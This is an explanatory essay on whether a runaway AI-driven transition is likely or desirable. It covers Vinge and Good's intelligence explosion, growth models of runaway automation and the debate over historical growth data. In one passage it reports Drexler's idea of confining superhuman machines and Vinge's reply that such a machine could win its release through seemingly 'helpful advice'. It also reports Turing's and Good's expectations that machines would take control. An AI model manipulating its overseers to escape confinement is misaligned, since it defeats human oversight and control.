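# Is an unmanageable technological transition likely, and would it be desirable?

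## The two questions and where they came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, in most accounts artificial intelligence, begins to change faster than people can follow or direct. The term was popularized mostly by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He did not think anyone could prevent this, writing that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought the result could be "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility.

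Vinge worried about what can more plainly be called an unmanageable transition, a technological change so fast or so far-reaching that people and institutions can no longer understand, correct or stop it in time. How likely such a change is depends on growth, engineering and politics. Whether it would be desirable is a separate question about what is worth having.

Vinge said more about the second question than "pretty bad". Extinction frightened him less than the prospect of minds of roughly human ability surviving as components inside larger minds, some of them with a one-sided dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today. In the best case he could think of, humans become their own successors, those who decline to change are treated kindly, and lives last as long as the universe allows. Even that troubled him, because a mind that lives indefinitely must grow or start repeating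 itself, and once it has grown enough it may feel little kinship with the person it began as. He ended by calling the new era "too different to fit into the classical frame of good and evil". That is closer to declining the question than to answering it, and it is hard to reconcile with "pretty bad", since anyone who counts extinction as bad is still using the old frame.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

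The word "singularity" came into the subject from an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of electronic computing, about how technology and the way people live were changing ever faster. Ulam wrote that this acceleration seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. This is Ulam's summary, so von Neumann's own wording is unknown. It gives no date or mechanism and does not mention intelligent machines. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, so the topic may well have been the course of civilization in general. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind.

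The argument about machines has a separate origin. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing in 1951 predicting that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German ciphers with Turing during the war, proposed a mechanism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). If engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, he argued, they could probably build one with that of a baby for many times the money, and one with that of the baby Newton for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" at that stage, which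 he guessed would come in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling but thought this unlikely. He also thought that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

The most quoted version came three years later, in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The term "intelligence explosion" now covers any rapid, self-sustaining acceleration of AI capability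 driven by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more.

The last step of that argument, the explosion, requires a premise about how large the improvements are and how long each one takes, which Good's famous passage doesn't include. If each machine can design a better one, improvement never stops, but the gains could shrink or take longer each time. For example, if the first improvement adds one unit of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, ability rises forever but never gets more than two units above where it started.

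On desirability, Good began the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He added that the machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition people often leave out when they quote him. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat reports a later statement he found among Good's papers, a biographical note written for an award in 1998. In it, Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared humanity to lemmings. He no longer believed that building the machine would be good for humanity, but he was, if anything, more certain that it was coming.

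Vinge's *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the idea in print. By 1993 he had combined Ulam's word with Good's mechanism and extended the mechanism beyond AI. He wrote that superhuman intelligence could arise in computers, in large networks together with their users, through very close links between a person and a machine, or through biology. The first three routes depend largely on hardware, and he based his dates on its steady improvement, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based his view of how fast change would follow on an analogy with evolution. People can test ideas in their heads thousands of times faster than natural selection can test them in the world, and a mind that tested them faster still would be to people roughly what people are to other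 animals. Both of Good's dates have passed, and Vinge's window has four years left.

### Three meanings of one word

People who say "the singularity" may mean very fast growth, a mathematical singularity (a finite date at which a quantity in a model becomes infinite) or a loss of human control. Each can occur without the others. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, explained the term as a place where some regularity breaks down, not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite.

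Computer hardware is an example of fast growth without a runaway. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but steady doubling gives a finite number at every date, and manufacturers planned new generations of chips years ahead. Vinge himself described a possible future in which hardware becomes extremely powerful, software is too poor to exploit it, and no runaway occurs.

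For a mathematical singularity alone, there is a population forecast from 1960. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to two millennia of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, gives their equation as dN/dt = aN^(1+k), where N is the population, a is a constant and the best-fitting k is about 1. Setting k to exactly 1 makes the percentage growth rate proportional to the population, and the solution is

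N(t) = 1 / (a(t₀ − t)),

where t₀ is doomsday. Each doubling of the population takes half of the time that remains, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t₀. The percentage growth rate at any moment is 1/(t₀ − t). In 1960, with 67 years to go, that was only about 1.5% a year, which is not fast by any ordinary standard. The real population was still slightly ahead of the curve in 1994, according to Willms. It dropped away around 2000, as the comparison in *End of the world in 2026?* shows, and the appointed Friday passed with a finite number of people alive. Von Foerster had never really believed in the infinity, as Time magazine reported when the forecast appeared. The singularity belonged to the equation and marked where the equation had to fail.

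People can also lose control when technology is barely changing. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, recalled the years from 1970 to 1990, when a war might have used tens of thousands of nuclear weapons within days, "perhaps without any conscious political trigger". Nuclear weapons were decades old by then, and no runaway improvement was under way. The danger was how quickly a war could unfold once it began. The pace of technical progress, fast or slow, is therefore not enough to show whether people are in control.

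### How strong a claim

Writers on this subject also make claims of very different strength, sometimes a paragraph apart.

- The transition is possible. Vinge conceded in 1993 that "maybe it won't happen at all". If single neurons compute far more than most researchers assumed, the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and hardware progress would level off before anything "woke up".
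- The transition is probable. Good's "more probable than not" in 1965 is a claim of this kind, and so are most forecasts with a date and a percentage.
- The transition is certain unless people act. On this view present trends lead there, but some decision that people could actually take would prevent it.
- The transition is certain whatever people do. Only this is an inevitability claim. Vinge made it when he wrote that progress would continue even if every government were in deadly fear of the outcome, because the competitive advantage of automation is too great.

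A single workable way of stopping the transition would refute the claim that it is inevitable. No trend can establish that claim, because a trend reflects only the decisions people have made, and the claim covers every decision they could make.

Vinge's own wording is also conditional. He says that if the transition *can* happen, it will. Someone who puts the chance that it is feasible at 60% and accepts the rest of his argument should give the transition a 60% chance. Vinge thought that no one could choose whether it comes, but that people had more influence over how. "We are the initiators", he wrote, with some freedom to set the initial conditions. He compared this to starting an avalanche, where a small push can send it one way or another, though it may not be clear which push is the right one.

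By 2005 Vinge had retreated to a more cautious claim. He called the transition "not at all a sure thing" but "the most likely non-catastrophic scenario". The transition could fit that description and still be improbable. If catastrophe has a 60% chance, the transition 25%, and all other futures together 15%, the transition is the most likely non-catastrophic future, but it has only a one in four chance of happening. The claim also mixes the question of likelihood with that of desirability, because it excludes the worst futures before ranking the rest by likelihood. Vinge confused the questions further by adding that the transition could itself be catastrophic.

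### Likely or unlikely, good or bad

Neither question settles the other, so a person can combine the answers in four ways, and someone in the early debate represents each combination. Good held two of the positions at different times. K. Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology in the 1980s, comes closest to "unlikely and bad". According to Vinge, Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming soon and threatened the human position, but argued that people could keep control of them by confining them, physically or with rules, and examining their results before using them. Vinge did not believe that confinement would hold. He argued that a machine thinking a million times faster than its jailers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set it free.

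The transhumanist philosopher Max More took the remaining position in 1998. He found the prospect attractive and looked forward to becoming superintelligent himself, but he expected economies and institutions to keep the change much slower than a runaway.

| | It would be good | It would be bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Likely** | Good in 1965: human survival depends on building the machine early | Good in 1998, as Barrat reports: nobody can stop the machines, and the result may be extinction |
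| **Unlikely** | More in 1998: an attractive prospect, but the rest of the world will slow it down | Drexler, as Vinge reports: a real threat, but people can confine the machines |

Good fits the first row only loosely. In 1965 he hoped for an explosion that a docile machine would help people to control. Some later writers have gone further and welcomed, on moral grounds, a transition that nobody controls. Vinge is even harder to place, because by 2005 his answer on whether the transition would be desirable depended on its speed. He saw many reasons for hope in a "soft takeoff", in which the change takes years, but he called a "hard takeoff", perhaps over in less than 100 hours and without obvious warning, a "Very Bad Thing".

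### Two faulty inferences

A likely transition is not necessarily a desirable one, although some people reason that everyone should accept it because it is coming. Good's 1998 note shows that someone can, without contradiction, think the machines unstoppable and expect the result to be terrible. A high probability does not weaken the case for prevention. Cutting the chance of a disaster from 90% to 80% removes as much expected harm as cutting it from 20% to 10%. Prevention would be pointless only if the transition were inevitable, and even then people could still work on when and how it happens. Accepting the transition can also help bring it about, if enough people who might have prevented it stop trying.

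The opposite mistake is to conclude that the transition will not happen because it would be terrible. To prevent it, someone has to see it coming, have the power to stop it, and want to stop it more than they want whatever they gain by continuing. Vinge's picture of frightened governments that carry on regardless may be false, but it is coherent. A more reasonable argument is that fear often moves people to act, but this needs evidence that they will act in time and that acting will work.

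Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that it can manage a technological transition. Vinge repeated the common defence of nuclear deterrence, that it "got us through the 20th century alive", but noted that there is essentially one experiment to observe. Fear of a disaster is also weak evidence that one is coming. Ulam recalled that after the Second World War von Neumann considered another calamity extremely likely and almost immediate, but von Neumann was wrong.

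## What growth theory requires for runaway growth

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion did not specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take. Economists who study long-run growth have to specify both, because their models are equations for how fast technology improves, given the existing technology and researchers. Most of the recent attempts to work out whether AI could cause runaway growth start from those equations, and much of the disagreement is about the values of a few numbers in them.

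### One equation, three regimes

Let A stand for the level of technology. The simplest equation in which technology feeds back on its own growth is

dA/dt = kA^p.

The left side is the speed at which A rises, k is a constant that sets the pace, and the exponent p is the strength of the feedback. If p is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the speed of improvement, so A grows by the same percentage every year. If p is below 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed, and the percentage growth rate falls as technology advances. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, which is super-exponential growth. Under this equation it is also hyperbolic, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date.

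Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so that growth begins at 10% a year whatever the value of p.

| | A after 10 years | A after 19 years | A after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 |
| p = 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| p = 1.5 | 4 | 400 | infinite |

Growth slows to 5% a year by year 20 in the first row and reaches 200% a year by year 19 in the last. The population curve that von Foerster and his colleagues fitted in 1960 belongs to the same family, with p at about 2.

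Even if the exponent p is above 1, the runaway may be too far off for anyone now alive to notice. With these starting values, growth reaches infinity after 1/((p − 1)k) years, which is 20 years for p = 1.5, 100 years for p = 1.1 and 1,000 years for p = 1.01.

The infinity also depends on the choice of a power law. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) gives the counterexample dA/dt = A log A, where the percentage growth rate again rises without limit but A is finite at every date. So growth can be super-exponential, and fast enough to overwhelm people, without a mathematical singularity. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite, but a curve that ends in infinity may still fit well for much of the time before that point.

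### Why ordinary growth does not run away

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published what is now the standard explanation, known as semi-endogenous growth. Research drives technology in his model, but the long-run pace depends on how fast the number of researchers grows. In Ord's notation the central equation is

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β).

L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is positive, because people find the easy ideas first and later ones take more effort. If the number of researchers stays fixed, this is the power-law equation with p = 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth fades.

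The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research, r, which is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) takes r to be about 0.32 for the US economy, based on earlier estimates. At that value, doubling research effort raises productivity by only about 25%, and a research workforce growing by 3% a year raises productivity by about 1% a year. Returns are low in many industries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exponent on existing technology is well below 1 in fields ranging from agriculture to semiconductors.

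Steady growth therefore needs ever more researchers, and so far researchers have been people. For much of history, better technology increased the population by providing more food, and some of the additional people had ideas that improved technology further. This feedback stopped when birth rates fell as countries became richer, because output could then double without any increase in the number of people looking for ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu see it as evidence for the model that it accounts for both the early acceleration and the levelling off of growth in the mid-20th century, though they acknowledge disputes over the quality of the early data.

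### Machines in place of people

AI matters in these models because, if it can do the job of a researcher or other worker, extra output can pay for more workers, much as extra food once supported more people. In models of AI research alone, growth runs away only if r is above 1. In models of the whole economy, a lower r is enough, because the extra output also pays for machines that produce more output.

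In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) analyzed several growth models and distinguished two outcomes that people often confuse. In a "Type I" growth explosion, growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at every date. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

A Type I explosion follows if machines do all the work of producing goods while technology improves at an ordinary steady rate. Output is then proportional to the stock of machines. Suppose that people invest a fifth of output in new machines, that 5% of machines wear out each year, and that the machines are worth two and a half years of output. The stock then grows by 3% a year. If technology doubles what each machine produces, the stock grows by 11% a year, and the next doubling raises that rate further.

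A Type II explosion follows if machines also do all the research, provided that existing ideas make new ones easier to find. Aghion and colleagues note that the evidence mostly suggests new ideas get harder to find. They write that AI might search for ideas better than people do, but it wouldn't change which ideas there are to find.

More surprisingly, they also derived a singularity in which machines do only some of the tasks. Let a be the share of goods-producing tasks that machines do and b the share of research tasks. Let e be the power to which ideas raise output, and q the exponent on existing ideas in research. The condition, in these letters, is

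[e/(1 − a)] × [b/(1 − q)] > 1.

Suppose e is 1 and machines do half the tasks of each kind. If q is 0.5, meaning that old ideas help a good deal, the left side is 2 and growth runs away. If q is −2, the left side is one third and growth does not run away. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use −2 in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, taking it from the literature on ideas getting harder to find. At that value, machines would have to do more than three quarters of the tasks of both kinds for growth to run away. The derivation also assumes that tasks can substitute for one another fairly easily. Aghion and colleagues say that if they cannot, runaway growth requires complete automation.

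Erdil and Besiroglu, both then at the research group Epoch AI, start from AI that can do all the work. Output in their model depends on ideas and on a stock of machines, and the returns to scale on that stock, here called d, are the percentage by which output rises when the stock rises by 1%. Their condition for hyperbolic growth is

r + d > 1.

With r at 0.32, growth accelerates only if d exceeds 0.68. At d = 0.68, a 1% improvement in ideas initially raises output by 1%. Part of the extra output buys machines, which raise output again, and the total gain comes to about 3.1%. If research receives a constant share of output, research effort also rises by 3.1%, which at r = 0.32 produces another 1% improvement in ideas, so the process just sustains itself. At d = 0.8 the next improvement is 1.6% and growth accelerates, while at d = 0.5 it is 0.64% and growth fades.

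A second copy of every factory, machine and worker should produce as much as the first, which would put d at 1, well above the threshold. But nobody can copy land, and energy and raw materials may not expand as fast as machines do. The result therefore depends on how much those inputs matter and on whether AI can replace people throughout the economy.

Their second argument does without any technological progress. If an AI worker is cheap enough, an economy can grow very fast just by building more of them. They call growth explosive when annual world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%, and they find that this happens if

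cost per AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where s is the share of output that people save and invest. They put the cost at about $15,000, from 2023 hardware prices and a best-guess estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. The economy would then need to save about 20% of output, which is ordinary for a rich country. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost is $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything. Cheaper hardware would ease this, and the authors expected prices to halve about every two and a half years. On the other hand, their figure leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

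After reviewing nine counterarguments, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even". This estimate is a judgment informed by the models, not the result of any equation in the paper.

The case for runaway growth from automating production is stronger than the case from automating research. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed this literature, conclude that automating all production would raise growth dramatically in a wide range of models, even with no change in how research is done. Automating research would speed up growth but may not be enough by itself to make it run away.

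### Loops that reinforce each other

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the economy as a network in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes super-exponential if these two feedback loops, one technological and one economic, are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

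Cunningham and colleagues build on that model by combining the loops. They multiply the percentage responses along each loop's links, then add the results for all the loops. Growth accelerates by itself if the total exceeds 1. For example, a 1% rise in the level of technology might raise the flow of discoveries by 0.2% directly, by 0.5% through better automated researchers, and by 0.4% through larger research budgets. Each loop's effect would fade on its own, but the total is 1.1, so growth accelerates. A study that finds one loop too weak on its own therefore doesn't rule out runaway growth.

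In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues get a singularity within six years by fully automating software research and automating only 5% of the tasks in other sectors. The six-year figure depends on the assumption that software research is fully automated. Predicting how soon AI could do that is the harder part of the forecast, and the simulation doesn't address it.

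Most of these models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. This requires research to keep dividing into more useful pieces that people or machines can work on at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that it is implausible to extend this assumption to automated research, because automation would take the number of researchers far beyond anything in the data. The article still predicts a technological explosion, but probably a later one.

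### Weak links

A weak link is a task that nobody can yet speed up and that limits total output however fast the other tasks become. How much it limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people switch from one thing to another when relative prices change. Every task is essential when this elasticity is below 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, for example, a 1% rise in the relative price of one task's output reduces its relative use by only 0.5%.

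Take an economy with two equally weighted tasks, X₁ and X₂, and an elasticity of 0.5. Total output is

Y = 2 / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂).

If both tasks start at 1, output is 1. If the first task, which is half the economy, becomes ten times as productive, output rises to 1.82. Even if it becomes infinitely productive, so that 1/X₁ disappears, output only doubles to 2.

That calculation leaves the people and machines from the first task idle. If all of them could move to the second task, X₂ would also double and output would reach 4. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula allows for this move, while the equivalent calculation in Jones and Tonetti holds everything else fixed. This is one reason the two papers give such different impressions of the same obstacle.

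The elasticity matters even more. The table below uses Jones and Tonetti's formula to show how many times larger output becomes if machines get infinitely good at tasks that make up a given share of the economy and no resources move to the remaining tasks.

| Share of the economy | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
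| One third (roughly cognitive work) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Nobody knows the true elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, and at that value infinitely productive machines in all cognitive work would raise output by only about 18%. If all the resources once spent on cognitive work also moved to other tasks, the gain would be nearly 80%. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but for substitution between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti point out that this differs from substitution between tasks, because firms can respond to high wages by giving more tasks to machines. The higher estimates may therefore understate how much weak links limit growth.

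There is a good argument for an elasticity below 1. Jones and Tonetti note that at 1 or above, infinite productivity in any single task would make total output infinite, and no one believes that infinitely productive arithmetic would do this. The growth of computing power is close to a test of the claim. Aghion and colleagues estimate that machine computation became about 10^11 times faster between the Second World War and 2016, with no acceleration in economic growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones making the same point about desktop computers, which are roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s but have not made their users 100 million times more productive.

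This is strong evidence that extreme progress in a few tasks is not enough. It is much weaker evidence about a technology that automates one task after another, because each newly automated task can remove a weak link. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that if 10% of tasks resisted automation and the elasticity were 0.5, output would still rise a hundredfold once the rest were automated and resources had moved. If that rise took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year.

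People may also create weak links deliberately, by keeping important decisions for themselves because they distrust the machines or because a law requires it. Erdil and Besiroglu treat both as raising the share of tasks that machines do not do. They think it plausible that explosive growth would not occur if that share were 25% and the elasticity about one third. Output in their formula would still rise eightfold, but spread over 20 years that is growth of 11% a year.

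### What past automation suggests about the pace

Jones and Tonetti, economists at Stanford, used US data from 1950 to 2023 to estimate how much growth in total factor productivity came from giving more tasks to machines. This is the output growth left after accounting for growth in labour and capital. If machines had improved as they did but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did, so the gain came from moving work from people to machines that were improving faster.

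They then added research to the model, let automation speed it up, and ran the model forward in two versions.

In the first scenario, AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the old trend. In the second, the entire economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved much faster. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks.

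The slow version is closer to a runaway than it appears from those numbers. In the model, growth settles down if an overall measure of feedback is below 1 and explodes if it is above 1. The measure is 2.06 in the fast version and 0.95 in the slow one. At 0.95, with population growing by 1% a year, long-run growth is 19% a year, though the economy takes more than a century to get anywhere near that rate. At 0.9, it would be 9%. The slow version predicts a long delay, and its eventual growth rate depends heavily on a feedback measure that no one can estimate that precisely.

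The history behind it is also shaky in places. The data on which tasks machines had taken over, and when, came from asking ChatGPT, a method the paper calls a "heroic measurement". If the true pace of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the smallest productivity gap between machines and people that fits the data falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The March 2026 draft is marked preliminary and carries a warning that its numbers may change.

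Critics mostly accept the mechanism and dispute the pace. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor responds to a version in which the fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040, and expects at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces the wider disagreement to weak links, which many economists treat as a serious constraint and many people who build AI do not. The pace of past automation cannot settle this, because every new use needed its own machine or program, and optimists argue that AI will not need that.

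In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gave a much lower estimate. According to Jones and Tonetti, he estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the following decade, or under 1% in total. Acemoglu multiplied the fraction of tasks that AI would affect within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks, and both factors come from judgments about the AI of the time. Aghion and Simon Bunel replied with different empirical choices and got 0.7 points a year. Acemoglu's calculation also leaves out the feedback that runaway growth requires, in which AI speeds up research and so improves itself. His estimate could therefore be right for its decade and still not show whether growth runs away later.

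### If machines can do every task

Long-run growth depends on whether the last weak link is ever automated. In Jones and Tonetti's model, if people must always do some tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, assumed to be 0.5% a year. If machines can do everything from some date on, growth explodes in both versions. In the slow version, growth in these two futures is nearly identical for 75 years, so people living through the first decades could not tell from growth figures which future they were in.

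In a third case, between these two, machines take over an ever larger share of tasks but never all of them. Models give different results for this case. Aghion and colleagues found that if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can stay steady while the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero. They suggest this may explain why growth did not speed up as automation spread in the 20th century. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), machines learn each task from data that the economy produces as it works. The last tasks are slow to automate, yet output still becomes infinite at a finite date once people can reinvest in more capital, because the data never wear out and keep improving the machines. Long-run wages stagnate in this model, as workers in effect train their replacements. Incomplete automation therefore does not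 rule out runaway growth, although Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth cannot accelerate until the vast majority of weak links have been eliminated.

Automating every task would not remove every limit on growth. Aghion and colleagues point to physical laws, such as the thermodynamic limit on power plant efficiency, which no amount of intelligence can raise. They also describe an economic limit. If each innovation displaces the previous one almost immediately, the private reward for human research falls towards zero, and innovation may taper off where research still needs some human work.

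Erdil and Besiroglu tried to quantify the physical limits on growth. Sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and buildings and towns cover only about one or two percent of habitable land. They calculate a 40% chance that a new obstacle appears before growth has accelerated tenfold, based on how often obstacles have appeared in the past, though they think the real chance is considerably lower. A limit far above present output would not, in practice, prevent runaway growth. At 30% a year, output takes almost 18 years to grow a hundredfold, which is ample time for a transition to become unmanageable.

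### From the model to the economy

A growth model can prove that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. With these models, we can state the premise missing from Good's argument precisely, in terms of r, d and the elasticity of substitution. They also show why a century of steady growth does not rule out runaway growth. Growth was steady while people were an essential input that could not be multiplied by raising output, and AI might change that.

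No model can show that its assumptions hold. Economists estimated r from human researchers, d from economies full of human workers, and the elasticity from periods in which machines did some tasks and people did others. Forecasters then apply those estimates to an economy with almost no human work in it, which Erdil and Besiroglu give as a reason for caution about their own conclusion. Fitting a model to past data also does little to narrow its predictions, since versions of Jones and Tonetti's model that match the same history lead to growth of 0.5% a year or to infinity. New observations can narrow the range, so William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, proposed tests of whether economic data show the trends that runaway growth would require.

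None of these models contains a variable for human control. Jones notes that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring the harm sooner, since breaking one link is enough to break a chain. A system that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to output, but someone could use it to hack the financial system while economic growth was still at 2%.

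## What the historical growth record shows

In growth theory, growth can fade, hold steady or keep accelerating, depending on a few numbers that nobody can measure well. The historical record offers another way to judge how likely each outcome is. Growth has sped up enormously over ten thousand years, and several researchers have asked what would happen if that continued.

### Three readings of the long record

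*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) uses population as a stand-in for technology and models the feedback in which better technology supports more people, who then have more ideas. If each person is equally likely to invent something, the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. Von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted a curve with this property in 1960, but without an economic explanation.

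Kremer took estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990 and compared the growth rate in each of 37 periods with the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more growth a year, with a standard error of 0.03. Population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates, or 62% once he corrected for the unequal lengths of the periods. He also estimated the power of population to which the growth rate is proportional, and got values from 0.9 to 1.4. With any power above zero, population would reach infinity at a finite date. In a second test, which did not depend on growth rates over time, he compared regions that had no contact with one another before 1500. Those with more land, and so more people to begin with, developed technology faster.

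Population growth has fallen by half from its peak of 2.1% a year in 1968. Kremer's fuller model allows for this by assuming that people have fewer children once they are rich enough. But population then stops being a good measure of technology, and later studies used economic output.

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson fitted world output since two million BC with a series of phases, or modes, each with its own constant growth rate. The average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting single hyperbola, which implied infinite output in 2004.

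| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The industrial figure is a projection. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years, and he thought the world was in the middle of a slow transition. If the next mode speeds up growth by about the same factor as earlier modes did, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Within six years of the change becoming noticeable, the economy would grow by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. The narrow range of doubling times overstates the precision of the estimate, since it comes from only three ratios, one of which compares the growth of the early human economy with the growth of animal brains. In a later abstract, Hanson wrote that the pattern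 "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) returned to a single accelerating curve but added chance, so that a shock such as the Black Death affects everything after it. His series starts in 10,000 BC, with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and ends in 2019, with world output at $73.6 trillion. He fitted the model to the series and simulated 10,000 possible histories. Starting from 2019, the median simulated history reaches infinite output in 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either side. Under the model, the chance of never reaching it is 1 in 10^69.

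Roodman takes the projection of infinite output as a sign that the human economy is unstable and could grow or shrink, not as a literal forecast. When he extended a related model to include natural resources that growth depletes, output collapsed instead of exploding.

### How much of this is data

The figures for early periods are mostly guesses. Roodman quotes McEvedy and Jones's standard atlas of historical population: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for the period from 10,000 BC to 400 BC and concluded they probably come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Output estimates for years before 1800 are no better, because they are largely population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income.

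A moderate error in the population estimates is enough to reverse the pattern of accelerating growth. In Kremer's table, population rises from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth increases from 0.037% a year before the year 1 to 0.061% after it. If the population in the year 1 was 255 million, 50% more than Kremer's figure, growth slowed from 0.042% to 0.034%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, rejected much of Garfinkel's case in the comments below it, but agreed that these data are too noisy to use and thought an error of a factor of two was quite plausible.

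Kremer had anticipated part of this objection. Underestimating the population at one date makes growth over the next period look too fast, so random errors make small populations seem to grow quickly and hide the pattern he was looking for. He also found similar results in three other sets of population estimates. These points are a fair answer to random error, but not to errors that several scholars share. The three studies also overlap in their sources, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Hanson used DeLong's (1998) output series, which has the same populations as Kremer's for 10,000 BC and the year 1, and Roodman starts from the same 4 million people.

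### One curve or a few jumps

Garfinkel's other objection is that a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration. When he fitted Kremer's kind of equation only to population before 1700, the exponent on population was between about −0.2 and 0.5. An exponent of zero means steady exponential growth, so the early data cannot rule that out. He also thought that foraging, farming and industrial economies differ too much for one equation to describe them all. For example, farmers can accumulate tools and draft animals in a way that nomadic foragers cannot, and industrial economies can draw on fossil fuels and organized research.

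Christiano replied that a model with three separate growth rates has more parameters than a single curve, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. He added that the model fits badly after 1500, where the data are best, and that dividing history into revolutions relies on the same sort of guesswork that Garfinkel distrusts. Garfinkel answered that growth during a transition need not look like a sum of steady phases, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas may have given population a one-off boost after 1500.

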